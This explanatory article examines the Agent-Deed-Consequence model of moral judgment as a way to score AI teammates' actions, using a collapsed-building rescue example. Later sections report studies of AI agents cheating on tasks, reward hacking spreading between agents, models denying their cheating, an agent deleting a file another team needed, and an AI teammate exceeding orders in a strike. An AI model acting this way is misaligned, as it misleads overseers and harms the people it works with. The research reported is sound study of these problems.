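# Veljko Dubljević's Agent-Deed-Consequence model applied to human–AI teams

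## What the model says and what the 2022 paper set out to do

According to the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model of moral judgment, people judge an act by weighing three things together: the character and intentions of whoever acted (the Agent), the act itself (the Deed) and what came of it (the Consequence). Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University who works on the neuroscience of ethics and the ethics of AI, developed the model with the neuroethicist Eric Racine, and they published it in 2014. In 2022, Dubljević and four colleagues proposed using it to guide and check AI systems that work in teams with people.

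### The three components

Each component matches one of the three theories that dominate academic ethics. The Agent corresponds to virtue ethics, which is about character and intention. The Deed corresponds to deontology, in which duties and rules require some actions and forbid others. The Consequence corresponds to consequentialism, which is about the balance of benefit and harm and whose best-known form is utilitarianism.

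In *The ADC of moral judgment*, Dubljevic and Racine (2014) developed the model to explain how people reach a moral verdict in moments without knowing how they reached it, not to say which theory is right. Their explanation relies on attribute substitution, a mental shortcut in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead. Judging how much blame or praise somebody deserves is harder than telling whether the person seems decent, whether the act was of a kind one shouldn't do, and whether things turned out well. Dubljevic and Racine propose that people settle these three easier questions unconsciously, through processes called "role-model entity", "action analysis" and "consequence tallying", and then quickly combine the results into one intuition.

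NC State's press release for the later AI work, *Mathematical Formula Tackles Complex Moral Decision-Making in AI*, describes a nurse who lies to an obnoxiously demanding patient in order to treat another who needs help more urgently. Most people think lying is bad but would accept this lie, a claim the release presents as common sense rather than as a survey result. In the model's terms, the Agent is good, the Deed is bad and the Consequence is good. A judgment based only on the Deed would condemn the nurse, and one based only on the Consequence would find nothing to excuse. The ADC model counts the lie against the nurse but lets the good Agent and Consequence outweigh it.

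Other cases are harder to resolve. *How do we make moral judgements?* (2014), a release from the IRCM, the Montréal research institute where Dubljević and Racine then worked, presents his example of a police case from Frankfurt. In October 2002, officers were holding a man they suspected of kidnapping an 11-year-old boy. Fearing for the boy's life, the officer in charge threatened the man with serious pain unless he revealed where the boy was. The threat worked, but the boy was already dead. Dubljević scored the Agent as positive (a dedicated officer), the Deed as negative (a threat of torture) and the Consequence as uncertain. He attributed the public controversy to what was uncertain when the officer had to decide.

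Published statements of the model differ on what it predicts when the components conflict. In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) predicted a positive judgment if all three components are positive and a negative one if all three are negative. For mixed cases they gave formulas such as [A+], [D-] and [C+] = [MJ+], where MJ stands for moral judgment. The nurse's lie has this pattern, so the predicted judgment is positive. The 2022 paper has a stricter rule, on which a judgment is negative if "some or all" of the components are negative. Read literally, this rule predicts a negative judgment of the nurse's lie. The stricter wording looks more like a slip in summarising than a change of theory, because the same paper goes on to propose a formula that adds weighted scores, in which a good score can make up for a bad one.

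### Why a team with a machine in it would need the model

In human–AI teaming (HAIT), people and AI systems work together on a shared task, and the AI makes some of the decisions itself. Writers on the subject often distinguish this from plain supervision. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024), for instance, treats supervisory control and human–machine teaming as two different approaches to keeping AI under human control. The 2022 proposal combines the two by making the AI a teammate whose ethics a human supervises, and its authors concede that this "may represent a novel definition" of teaming.

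In *Ethics in human–AI teaming*, Pflanzer, Traylor and colleagues (2022) begin their case for giving a human–AI team an ethical model with situations in which there is no time to ask a person. They imagine a building that has partly collapsed, as one did in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. Rescuers send in a small robot, whose AI has to choose where to search and how long to spend on each survivor. Suppose the robot can get one survivor out quickly only by amputating the person's legs. It could amputate, try a slower extraction, or leave the person and look for others, and each minute it spends on one survivor may mean that another dies.

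Similar problems arise in hospitals and homes with carebots, which are robots or voice devices that help patients or old people or keep them company. In the NC State release, Dubljević describes a carebot with two patients. One is unconscious and needs urgent care, while the other has less urgent needs but demands to be treated first. The carebot has to decide whom to treat first, and the case also raises the question of whether it may treat someone who cannot consent.

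The third setting is war. In 2022 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced In the Moment, a programme to build algorithms that can make decisions without human involvement in fields such as combat triage, the sorting of the wounded by urgency. Pflanzer and colleagues think the idea could extend to disaster relief. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) also expected teams to meet moral problems early, and in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* they too named the military and healthcare as likely first users.

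Because time is short, a machine will sometimes make choices that matter morally, but that alone is no reason to base those choices on a model of human moral psychology. A fixed list of prohibitions, or a program that simply maximised the number of survivors, would be just as fast. Two further arguments support using such a model. In the release, Dubljević objects that earlier attempts to build ethics into AI concentrated on utilitarian reasoning and so missed much of what people care about. The second argument, made in the paper, is that people will trust and adopt these systems, or reject them, according to how the systems respond to moral dilemmas, so it helps if the machine's choices reflect considerations that people recognise. This is a good reason to expect people to accept the systems, but the choices could still be wrong, since a model that describes how people judge may reproduce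 their mistakes.

### Aim, authors and main claim

The paper appeared online in *AI and Ethics* on 20 September 2022 and is in the journal's 2023 volume, so citations give either year. Dubljević was the corresponding author. His co-authors were Michael Pflanzer and Zachary Traylor, who were then doctoral students at NC State; Chang Nam, a professor of industrial and systems engineering there; and Joseph Lyons, who works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

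The stated goal of the 2022 paper was to investigate how far the ADC model can meet the challenges facing human–AI teams that try to behave ethically. The paper combines a conceptual proposal with a literature review, and it reports no new experiment or working system. It begins with the ethical theories, a set of principles for AI, and the model with its formula. It then discusses the difficulties of judging a machine by its character, deeds and outcomes. Lyons returned to this worry a year later in *Responsible (use of) AI* (Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues, 2023), which warned that applying human ethical concepts to AI "may be fraught with problems". The rest of the 2022 paper reviews the evidence on three kinds of carebot (voice assistants, robotic animals and humanoid robots) and lists open research questions.

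The central claim is that one algorithm can serve several ethical theories, because each component in the formula has a weight, or share of the total, that a programmer or user can change. Someone who leans consequentialist can put most of the weight on the Consequence, and someone who cares more about duties can move it to the Deed, without rewriting the program. Pflanzer and colleagues count this as a major benefit because it can "sidestep philosophical debate" over which theory is best, which they think holds up development.

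The weights seem to postpone the debate, because somebody still has to choose the numbers. A hospital that gives the Consequence 60 per cent of the total has taken a side, knowingly or not. The authors more or less accept this. They want a supervising human, whom they call a "human moral agent", to answer for the weights and be able to explain the choice of ethical framework. The weights are still useful in practice because they reduce the disagreement to three numbers that anyone can inspect, dispute and change.

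The freedom to change the weights is in tension with the model's origins, though. The authors would ideally like the weights to match those that people use. In NC State's *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dubljević describes the three components as "equally important aspects", none of which dominates. If that description of human judgment is correct, an algorithm with very unequal weights carries out the policy of whoever set it up instead of imitating human judgment. A designer might reasonably want a machine to do either, but can't always have both.

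### Nine principles that stay outside the formula

Before they reach the formula, Pflanzer and colleagues set out nine principles of AI ethics. Their reference for the list is a 2020 study by Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević of how the media portray the ethical issues of AI. They sort the nine into three groups:

- Avoiding undesired results: fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, safety and security, and human control of technology.
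- Acting responsibly: transparency and explainability, and accountability.
- Supplying the ethical values that AI lacks: promotion of human values, professional responsibility, and sustainable development.

For each principle, a table gives a definition, one line for each of the three ethical theories, and what the principle means for a human–AI team. Paraphrases of the entries for privacy and human control follow.

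| | Privacy | Human control of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | People can consent, are safe from surveillance and control the use of their data | AI stays under human control, and those it affects can review it |
| Deontology | Protect the individual's data from surveillance | AI should not lead to dehumanization |
| Virtue ethics | Keep users' data safe where there is consent | Humans remain in control of AI |
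| Consequentialism | Prevent misuse of data | Lack of human control has bad effects |
| For the team | Guard sensitive information, make everyone feel secure at work, and evaluate the outcomes of using the AI | Make the AI's goals, behaviour and assumptions transparent, keep human control at a maximum, and deploy the AI fully only after the team has experience with it in that setting |

The last row is the most useful, because a hospital could turn "deploy only after experience in that setting" into a schedule of supervised trials. The three rows above it are less informative than their labels suggest. The virtue-ethics entry on human control mentions no virtue and only restates the principle, and the consequentialist entry on privacy could be read as a duty. Since all three theories favour privacy and human control, the entries don't show how the theories would disagree in a hard case, which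 is the only time the weights make much difference. Sustainable development fits teams least well. *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* argues in its accepted manuscript that the principle concerns teams because there would be no teams if global warming and waste destroyed the earth.

The row on human control also conflicts with the paper's purpose. A robot under "maximum" human control would have to wait for instructions, but the paper includes the collapsed building and the combat triage because there may be no time to give any.

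The formula contains only three scores and three weights, so none of the nine principles appears in it. The principles could be connected to it through deontology, the theory behind the Deed, because each principle has a line for deontology. Suppose a carebot could send recordings of a patient's nights to its manufacturer. A designer could instruct the system to lower the Deed score for any breach of privacy, and the Consequence score for the misuse that might follow. But the paper gives no such instruction and doesn't specify how much a breach should lower the scores. The formula also doesn't make any principle binding. Even if the designer did lower the Deed score, a high enough Consequence score could offset the reduction. A team that wanted privacy as a firm limit would have to add it as a separate rule.

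### The human in the loop

The abstract changed between the accepted manuscript and the published article. According to both versions, machines cannot yet compute ethical principles and the theories that justify them. The manuscript version adds that "a human must remain 'in the loop' to arbitrate ethical considerations". The published version omits that clause and moves directly to the value of models such as the ADC model. Someone who read only the published abstract could conclude that the model fills the role the manuscript gives to a person.

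The authors may have cut the clause only to save space, since they also cut the manuscript's closing sentence, which praised the algorithm as flexible and as a novel solution. The body of the published article still includes a supervising human, whose role the missing clause did not describe very well. "In the loop" usually means that someone approves or corrects decisions as they come up. In the article, the supervising human sets or approves the weights beforehand and justifies them afterwards, which is about all a person could do for a robot already under the rubble.

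A smaller revision affects the meaning of "Agent". The manuscript's example of a judgment about Agents is whether a particular person is "more worth saving", which concerns the victim rather than whoever is acting. The published article changes the phrase to "more virtuous". This returns the component to character, as in the 2014 model, although it remains unclear whose character is meant when a robot performs the rescue.

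The 2022 paper treats human supervision as a temporary arrangement. Supervised systems would "bridge the gap" until AI has proved reliable enough to act alone, "if that day ever comes".

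## Scoring an AI teammate's conduct with the formula

The formula gives each action that an AI teammate might take a single number, its moral value M:

M = (A × WA) + (D × WD) + (C × WC)

A, D and C are ratings of the Agent, the Deed and the Consequence, each between 1 and 5. Their weights, WA, WD and WC, add up to 1, so M can't exceed 5. The action with the highest M is the most desirable.

A programmer or user sets the weights, but in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* the AI supplies the ratings, applying "definitions and examples given by the three moral theories". Rating is harder than choosing three weights. To rate a Deed, the AI has to recognise that cutting off somebody's leg without asking is wrong, and then decide how wrong it is. The paper doesn't describe how the AI would do either.

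The authors also state that the formula can only evaluate solutions, not develop them. Another part of the system has to propose the actions, and the formula only ranks those. They set no value of M below which the robot should do nothing, so if every proposed action is terrible, the robot still chooses the least terrible one.

### Three rescues from one building

The worked example returns to the collapsed building, where a robot finds two people. One is conscious and in severe pain, with a leg stuck under debris. The other is free but unconscious, with a bleeding head wound. Two more victims lie deeper inside, but the robot cannot know this. The rest of the building could collapse at any moment.

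The authors imagine three versions of the rescue. In the first, the robot amputates without asking, gives first aid and takes both people out immediately. Both recover, but a later search shows that the robot could have saved two more. In the second, the conscious person agrees to the amputation. The robot explains that there may be other victims and argues for looking, but the person orders it to take the two of them out first, and it obeys. The outcome is the same. In the third, the person agrees to the amputation and gives the same order, but the robot disobeys and keeps searching, at greater risk to the two people already found. It brings out two more, returns for the first two, and all four recover.

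The table gives the authors' ratings and totals, with the weights in the order Agent, Deed, Consequence.

| | A | D | C | M with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | M with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving without asking | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Obeying | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Searching on | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Obeying earns the top Agent rating because the robot helped, followed orders and told the person everything relevant. Continuing the search loses one Agent point for disobedience but gains two Consequence points. Both sets of weights favour the Consequence because the imagined programmers made saving as many people as possible the main goal. The paper concludes that an AI able to compute all three versions at once would rate continuing the search as the most ethical choice.

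All three versions include an amputation, so the example doesn't test whether the robot should amputate at all, even though the authors give that as an example of a question about Deeds.

### What the weights and the ratings decide

The calculations from here on apply the paper's formula to its ratings, except where a changed rating is mentioned. None of them appears in the paper.

Both sets of weights put the three rescues in the same order. Raising WC from 0.4 to 0.6 widens the lead of searching on over obeying from 0.5 to 1.0. Obeying is one point ahead on the Agent and two points behind on the Consequence, so it scores higher only if WA is more than twice WC. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for example, obeying scores 4.4 and searching on scores 4.2. Few rescue services would choose these weights, since they make the robot's character count three times as much as whether people live.

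WD doesn't affect the order, because all three rescues have a Deed rating of 4. A strict deontologist, who believes that only duties matter and so sets WD to 1, would get a three-way tie. The example therefore gives them no guidance, even though it is meant to show one algorithm serving several ethical theories.

The tie comes from how the authors rate the amputations. When the robot doesn't ask for consent, it gets a 4 because it "attempted the most efficient method of possibly saving both people". When it has consent and obeys, it also gets a 4, and the authors note that it did not save more people. Efficiency and the number of people saved both belong under the Consequence. Consent, which belongs under the Deed if anything does, makes no difference to the score.

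If the robot keeps searching, it overrides a conscious person's order and risks two lives. The authors deduct a point for this under the Agent and nothing under the Deed. Suppose another rater thought it a serious wrong and gave the Deed a 2. Under the first set of weights, continuing to search would then score 3.8, below obeying at 3.9. Under the second, it would still score higher than obeying, 4.2 to 3.6. Disagreement over a single rating can therefore change the robot's choice, while switching between the two sets of weights does not change it under the authors' own ratings.

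In a note to their table, the authors call the ratings "arbitrary" and offer examples without a scale for deriving them. They later concede that rating outcomes on an ethical scale would be very subjective unless somebody monitored it closely. This is a fair defence of the table, which only has to show how the sum works. It is less helpful to the supervising human, who has to justify the weights while the AI produces the ratings that may decide the result.

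### When good scores make up for a bad one

A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that good scores can offset a bad one. A well-meaning robot that amputates someone's leg despite their explicit refusal, and thereby saves everyone in the building, might be rated 5 for Agent, 1 for Deed and 5 for Consequence. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, it scores 4.2, well above the robot that asked for consent and obeyed. Under those weights, the worst possible Deed can lower an action's score by at most 0.8, whereas saving two more people, as the authors rate it, raises the score by 1.2.

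This conflicts with the paper's other rule, that one negative component is enough for a negative judgment. Other statements of the model avoid the contradiction by predicting less. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, a short commentary from the same year, predict a negative judgment only if all three components are negative. So does *Morality on the road*, a later study of traffic situations, which adds that acceptability becomes harder to rate when the components conflict. The formula still gives an exact number for these mixed cases.

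Dubljević wanted the model to allow some compensation from early on. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, 2020) gives the example of a lorry that has broken down on a country road with a no-passing line. A utilitarian car would wait behind it forever, he suggests, because no lives are in danger, while a car using the ADC model could cross the line if no immediate harm would result, a choice hardly anyone would object to.

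Dubljević's cars would also distinguish high-stakes situations, where lives are at risk, from low-stakes ones, but the 2022 formula has no term for stakes. A broken traffic rule and a forced amputation therefore differ only in their ratings on a five-point scale. A designer could protect duties by raising WD, the weight on the Deed. If the ratings are whole numbers and WD is above 0.8, no improvement in the Agent and Consequence ratings can make up for one point lost on the Deed. But then the robot would let people die to avoid a slightly worse Deed rating. Banning any action with a Deed rating of 1 would be less drastic, though it would add a rule to the formula.

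### Choosing before the outcome is known

Continuing the search gets a 5 for the Consequence because it worked, but when the robot has to choose, it doesn't know whether anyone else is alive inside or whether the building will hold. The 3 for obeying also depends on hindsight, since it reflects two victims nobody knew about at the time.

The authors acknowledge this difficulty. They say that raters or programmers can fill in C after the event to audit the AI's behaviour, or the AI can predict C "with an acceptable degree of error" when deciding what to do. Their example uses ratings suited to an audit, but they draw from it a conclusion about what the AI would decide.

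Suppose that, in the example, continuing the search succeeds with probability p, which gives a Consequence rating of 5. Otherwise the building collapses and kills everyone, which gives a rating of 1. The expected rating is then 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. The other ratings stay the same, including the Consequence rating of 3 for obeying.

- With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, searching on scores 2.8 + 1.6p. It beats obeying, at 3.9, only if p is above about 0.69.
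- With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, it scores 2.2 + 2.4p. It beats obeying, at 3.6, only if p is above about 0.58.

The choice of weights now matters. If the chance of success is 65 per cent, the robot obeys under the first set and searches on under the second. Both thresholds are above one half, the point at which searching on would save as many people on average as obeying, because obeying earns an extra Agent point. The robot would therefore give up some expected lives to respect the order of a person whose life it would be risking. Many people would find that reasonable, and the formula is good at making such trade-offs explicit. But the two thresholds are only about a tenth apart, and a robot in the rubble probably could not estimate its chances that precisely.

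Coin and Dubljević handle missing information differently. They use the same three rescues, without rating them, and propose a scale from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive), where 0 means the information is unavailable. They had criticised METHAD, a clinical ethics program, for lacking a neutral midpoint, which they thought biased it towards intervening.

Subtracting 3 from every rating converts the 1-to-5 scale to their −2-to-2 scale without changing the order of the totals. If the robot can't predict the result of continuing to search, however, it has to enter 0 for that action's Consequence, which is also what obeying's 3 becomes on the new scale. Obeying then wins under both sets of weights, by 0.9 to 0.6 and by 0.6 to 0.4. The same formula can therefore favor the opposite action when a consequence is unknown. Zero could also separate acceptable from unacceptable actions,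 which would give the robot a reason not to act when every total is negative.

### Who settles the numbers

The authors want to avoid the debate over ethical theories by making the weights adjustable, but designers also make an ethical choice when they decide what a 5 means. In the example, saving four people out of four earns a 5 and saving two earns a 3. If the designers had reserved the 5 for disasters in which a rescue saves hundreds, saving two and saving four might both earn a 3, and obeying would score higher than searching on, even with the same weights. Adding up the scores is an ethical choice too, because ethical theories disagree about whether a duty can be weighed against a benefit at all, as well as about how much each should count.

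Dubljević had defended the model's neutrality in 2020 by arguing that people disagree mainly about the ultimate basis of morality and agree on many practical matters. He cited the discussions behind Germany's ethics code for automated driving, which reached consensus on most practical questions despite considerable disagreement. This is good evidence that people with different theories can agree on rules, but they did so by arguing about the rules, which the weights are supposed to make unnecessary. His other comparison, with countries that drive on different sides of the road, is weaker because either side works as long as everyone keeps to it, whereas changing the weights can change who is rescued from the rubble.

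The weights that people already use don't settle which weights the formula should use. Critics object that a description of how people judge doesn't establish how they ought to judge. Dubljević replied with the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that facts about human beings limit what morality can demand of them. Since people do judge as the model describes, he thought it reasonable to presume the model morally sound until a critic shows otherwise. Even if he is right, the principle doesn't rule out either of the paper's two sets of weights, because people are capable of living by either one.

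Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, considers the ADC model a promising description of moral judgment, but argues that no description can make an AI-assisted clinical decision legitimate. Legitimacy requires the people with a stake in the decision to take part in deliberating about it. Coin and Dubljević partly meet this requirement, since they don't want a single user to define the parameters and want to test the scenarios on several groups of stakeholders first. The teaming paper calls only for a supervising human who can justify the weights. Having someone who can explain the weights is better than having no one, but the trapped survivor may understand the explanation and still reject it.

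Coin and Dubljević add a restriction that the teaming paper lacks. They assume that AI would at first make decisions only in morally unambiguous situations, where the three components are all positive or all negative. On any ordinary reading, this excludes the collapsed building. But the teaming paper rates continuing to search at 4 or above on every component, so it would pass as a clear case, a result that reflects the ratings more than the rescue itself. In clear cases the weights have no effect, because an action that is good on all three components scores higher than one that is bad on all three, whatever the weights are. The flexibility that the authors count as a major benefit would therefore have no use until the restriction was lifted.

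In the Moment, the DARPA programme that the 2022 paper names as a future use, has started with hard cases. Its researchers match an AI's triage decisions to those of a particular person, and one trait they measure is how far someone would search for more patients instead of staying with the current ones. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports tests in which 64 military medical staff preferred to delegate to the matched AI over an unmatched one in 85 per cent of forced choices.

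Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains that a language model rates how well each option reflects each trait, and the system picks the option closest to the target person's profile. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which presents the method in detail, expresses such profiles as values between 0 and 1. In the 2022 formula's weighted sum, more of a trait is always better, but with this method an option that strongly favours searching is a poor match for a medic who is only moderately inclined to search. The method determines whose priorities the machine follows, but not whether those priorities are good, and a medic with bad priorities might well prefer an AI that shared them. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the same methods in October 2025, in which medics learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was AI. Dstl's *Military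 medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the trials but gives no results.

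## Character, deeds and outcomes when the one judged is a machine

Rating a robot with the ADC model requires deciding what character, deeds and outcomes mean for a machine. In the 2022 paper, character is the least settled of the three.

### Whose character the Agent rating measures

In the collapsed-building case, the Agent component assesses the robot's own character, although the phrase "more worth saving" in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* would make it a rating of the victims. The component can also assess the intent of whoever gives the AI an order. This use is closest to the 2014 model because there are human motives to assess. If a nephew tells a carebot to keep visitors away from his aunt, it matters whether he wants to let her rest or to isolate her.

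If A measured lasting character, it could not change the robot's choice among three actions. The robot has the same character whichever action it picks, so A would add the same amount to every total. With an Agent rating of 4 for every rescue, leaving without asking and obeying would both score 3.6 under the first set of weights, and the survivor's orders would make no difference. The authors' Agent ratings differ only because they reflect conduct, such as obeying, that arguably belongs under the Deed.

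Rating the victims' characters could change the robot's choice, but for a bad reason. If the robot could reach only one of two people, it would favour the more virtuous one, which is hard to reconcile with the fairness principle on the paper's list. It would also have to know the characters of strangers under rubble. The intent behind an order is more useful, since it can give the robot a reason to refuse one of two identically worded orders. It doesn't help when nobody has given an order, as in the first rescue.

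It is also doubtful that obedience should earn the top Agent rating. Mirsky (2025), in *Bad AI, Good AI*, questions the common assumption that artificial teammates should be compliant, and sets the challenge of building a guide robot that can "intelligently disobey". Guide dogs already disobey when their handlers tell them to step into traffic. Under the ratings used for the collapsed building, a guide robot that refused would lose an Agent point and need higher Deed or Consequence ratings to offset the loss.

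### Seeming trustworthy and being so

The paper replaces virtue with three qualities from research on trust between people. Ability is competence at the task. Benevolence means having the other person's interests at heart, and integrity means having stable and acceptable values that guide behaviour. That research measures how people perceive these qualities, and so how trustworthy someone seems.

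When people decide whether to trust a machine, its ability tends to matter much more than its benevolence or integrity. This may partly be because the machines in the experiments had little opportunity to show either of the other qualities. Lyons and colleagues also point out that people tend to think of machines in terms of performance and of other people in terms of relationships.

In an experiment by Lyons, people saw more benevolence and integrity in a security robot described as self-sacrificing than in one described as protecting itself. In a follow-up, the benefit was largest when the self-sacrificing robot also had full control of its actions, with no remote operator. Good intentions seem to count for more when the machine can act on them. Lyons and colleagues imagine a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help and then drives past because it has no authority to leave its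 programmed route.

Impressions of ability can be badly wrong too. The 2022 paper cites an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which most people followed an evacuation robot down paths that led to no exit, even though it had made obvious errors and the exit signs were in plain view. Other research found that people see male-looking robots as more agentic than female-looking ones, so an Agent rating based on such impressions could change with the robot's appearance.

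Testers can instead count what AI agents do. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

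On computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 per cent, so even the developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. A teammate could hardly guess these differences from how politely each model talks. These figures can't supply an Agent rating for a rescue robot, because cheating at computer tasks is very different from abandoning a victim, but similar tests of rescue work could.

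Even a rating based on tests might not hold once the agent joins a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94 per cent cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no record of teammates' work, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

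The 2022 paper's definition of integrity requires stable values, but the conduct of these agents depended heavily on the others around them. People also copy dishonest colleagues. Even so, a rescue service that tested each robot alone could misjudge how several would behave together.

### When a deed counts as the machine's own

The paper's discussion of the Deed is mostly about when it makes sense to judge a machine for what it does. It gives four conditions:

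- Agency: the AI controls the action, and testers, users and bystanders know that it does.
- Explanation: the AI can give the reasons for its behaviour and say why an error occurred.
- Learning: its training gave it a chance to learn an appropriate response.
- Transparency: designers, testers, users and onlookers can follow both the behaviour and the reasoning behind it.

A robot under remote control fails the first condition, so its operator is responsible for the amputation. The third condition extends responsibility to the people who trained the machine. If a robot's training data covered only adults, for instance, its developers would share responsibility when it mishandled a trapped child. The authors want the human members of the team to check whether the data suit the intended use. Lyons and colleagues compare this with professional training, noting that people trust an unfamiliar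 doctor because they know what doctors learn, but wouldn't trust the same doctor to repair a car.

Explanations can limit a loss of trust. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot departed from its operator's plan. Trust fell, but much less when the robot explained what it had observed. With that explanation, people thought the robot was just as able as before.

An explanation can also be false, so transparency has to be a separate condition. Designers can, for example, build in records of key decisions for testers to check. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that all five models in the institute's tests on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when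 asked. A rescue robot that gave a plausible but false reason for disobeying would appear to meet the explanation condition, and only a record of its decisions could show that the reason was false.

The four conditions help people decide whether a bad Deed rating reflects on the machine, its operator or its developers, but none of them determines whether the robot should amputate. The robot could control its actions, explain them honestly and still do something terrible, so rating the Deed also requires an account of which acts are wrong.

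### Harsher standards and a smaller share of the blame

People also judge outcomes differently when a machine causes them. Lyons and colleagues cite a large survey in which drivers considered accidents involving autonomous vehicles more severe than accidents caused by people. The 2022 paper attributes such differences to expectations. Because people expect machines to perform well and consistently, an error lowers their opinion of a machine more than their opinion of a person.

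Yet the paper also reports that robots often receive far less blame than people, though the blame increases when experimenters describe them as autonomous. Both findings can be true, because an accident may seem dreadful and destroy trust in the machine while observers blame a person who could have chosen differently.

However, Lyons and colleagues cite studies by Sundvall and colleagues in which people blamed a robot more harshly than a human for the same utilitarian choice to save two boaters who had caused an accident rather than its innocent victim. A formula that gives most of its weight to the Consequence would tend to recommend that choice.

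The authors say that anyone applying ethical models to AI must account for this bias, but they don't say how. A designer could give a death a lower Consequence rating when a machine causes it, which would match public opinion, or could ignore who caused it, since the victim dies either way. Ignoring the cause seems right for choosing a rescue, but the lower rating might better predict whether the public will tolerate the robot afterwards.

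Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, studied how a machine teammate's unethical behavior affects a team. Forty teams, each with two people and one autonomous teammate, completed three missions in a simulated environment. In every mission the autonomous teammate acted ethically or unethically, then issued an apology or a denial. In the unethical case, as Lyons and colleagues describe it, the team had orders to avoid collateral damage in an air strike, but the AI carried out one that caused a great deal.

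Unethical machine teammates significantly reduced people's trust in the machine and in the whole team, and neither the apology nor the denial restored it. The team's score was no lower and the unethical teammates were faster, so an organisation that looked only at scores and speed would have no reason to replace the machine.

The strike broke an order and harmed bystanders, so the participants may have been reacting to the Deed, the Consequence or both. Lyons and colleagues call the strike a violation of virtue ethics, which would put it under the Agent. An experiment testing the ADC model would have to vary the components separately, for instance by including a forbidden strike that hurt nobody.

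The 14 US Air Force pilots interviewed by Lopez and colleagues saw themselves as parents of a developing machine and would feel responsible for its behaviour. They might not lose trust in it for acting unethically until they considered it mature. After that, to trust it again, they would want to understand its processing and hear how it was improving, neither of which an apology or a denial alone would provide. They worried that they might not be able to understand the processing.

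Later experiments suggest that other people would hold the human responsible too. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 1,801 participants. Each participant read about a two-member bank team that had made an error in handling loans. The first member was a human, either the participant or someone else, and the second was an AI or another human. Nothing indicated which member had caused the error. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 assigned all of it to the first member. The table gives the average scores.

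| Experiment | First member | Error | With an AI | With a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | Someone else | Falsified client finances | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Participant | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
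| 4 | Participant | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, the human's share was between 7 and 14 points higher with an AI partner. (Nyilasy and colleagues print two values for one of the averages.) In the second experiment, participants also said how autonomous each team member seemed, and the AI's lower perceived autonomy statistically accounted for just under half of the effect. In the fourth, how much of a mind people saw in the AI did not explain the effect.

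The studies used imagined cases from one industry, were not preregistered, and measured responsibility on a scale that left out the bank and the software vendor. Still, the results should worry anyone who agrees to be the supervising human, because people may hold that person responsible for the machine's errors as well as for the weights. Nyilasy and colleagues advise organisations to make clear who can override the AI and document how decisions are made. They also suggest testing whether the effect reverses when an AI has broad authority, as a robot in the rubble would.

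### Which machines people treat as teammates

In 2022, the authors expected people's judgments of a machine to depend heavily on its form. They thought people might see voice devices such as ElliQ as mere gadgets and judge them mainly by results. Robotic animals such as PARO, which looks like a baby seal, seem benevolent, but people don't hold them accountable or regard them as equal team members. Humanoids come closest to being teammates. When a supermarket ended its trial of the humanoid robot Pepper, some employees were sorry to lose their "artificial coworker".

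Since then, language models have enabled machines without bodies to pass as human teammates. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) had 217 students discuss online, in groups of three, whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. In 62 of the 93 groups, one member was secretly a GPT-5 agent that acted either supportive or contrarian. Detection rates were 29 per cent for the supportive agent and 24 per cent for the contrarian one.

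With the supportive agent, students gave reasons or qualifications for 86 per cent of their claims on average, compared with 76 per cent in all-human groups. With the contrarian agent, the average was 77 per cent. Whether students changed their final decisions depended mainly on their initial positions, not on whether their group included an AI. Because the experimenters hid the AI, the study can't show how people judge a teammate they know to be a machine. But it suggests that an AI can improve a team's moral reasoning without making the decision itself, and the formula can't represent that contribution.

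### Should anyone call the AI ethical?

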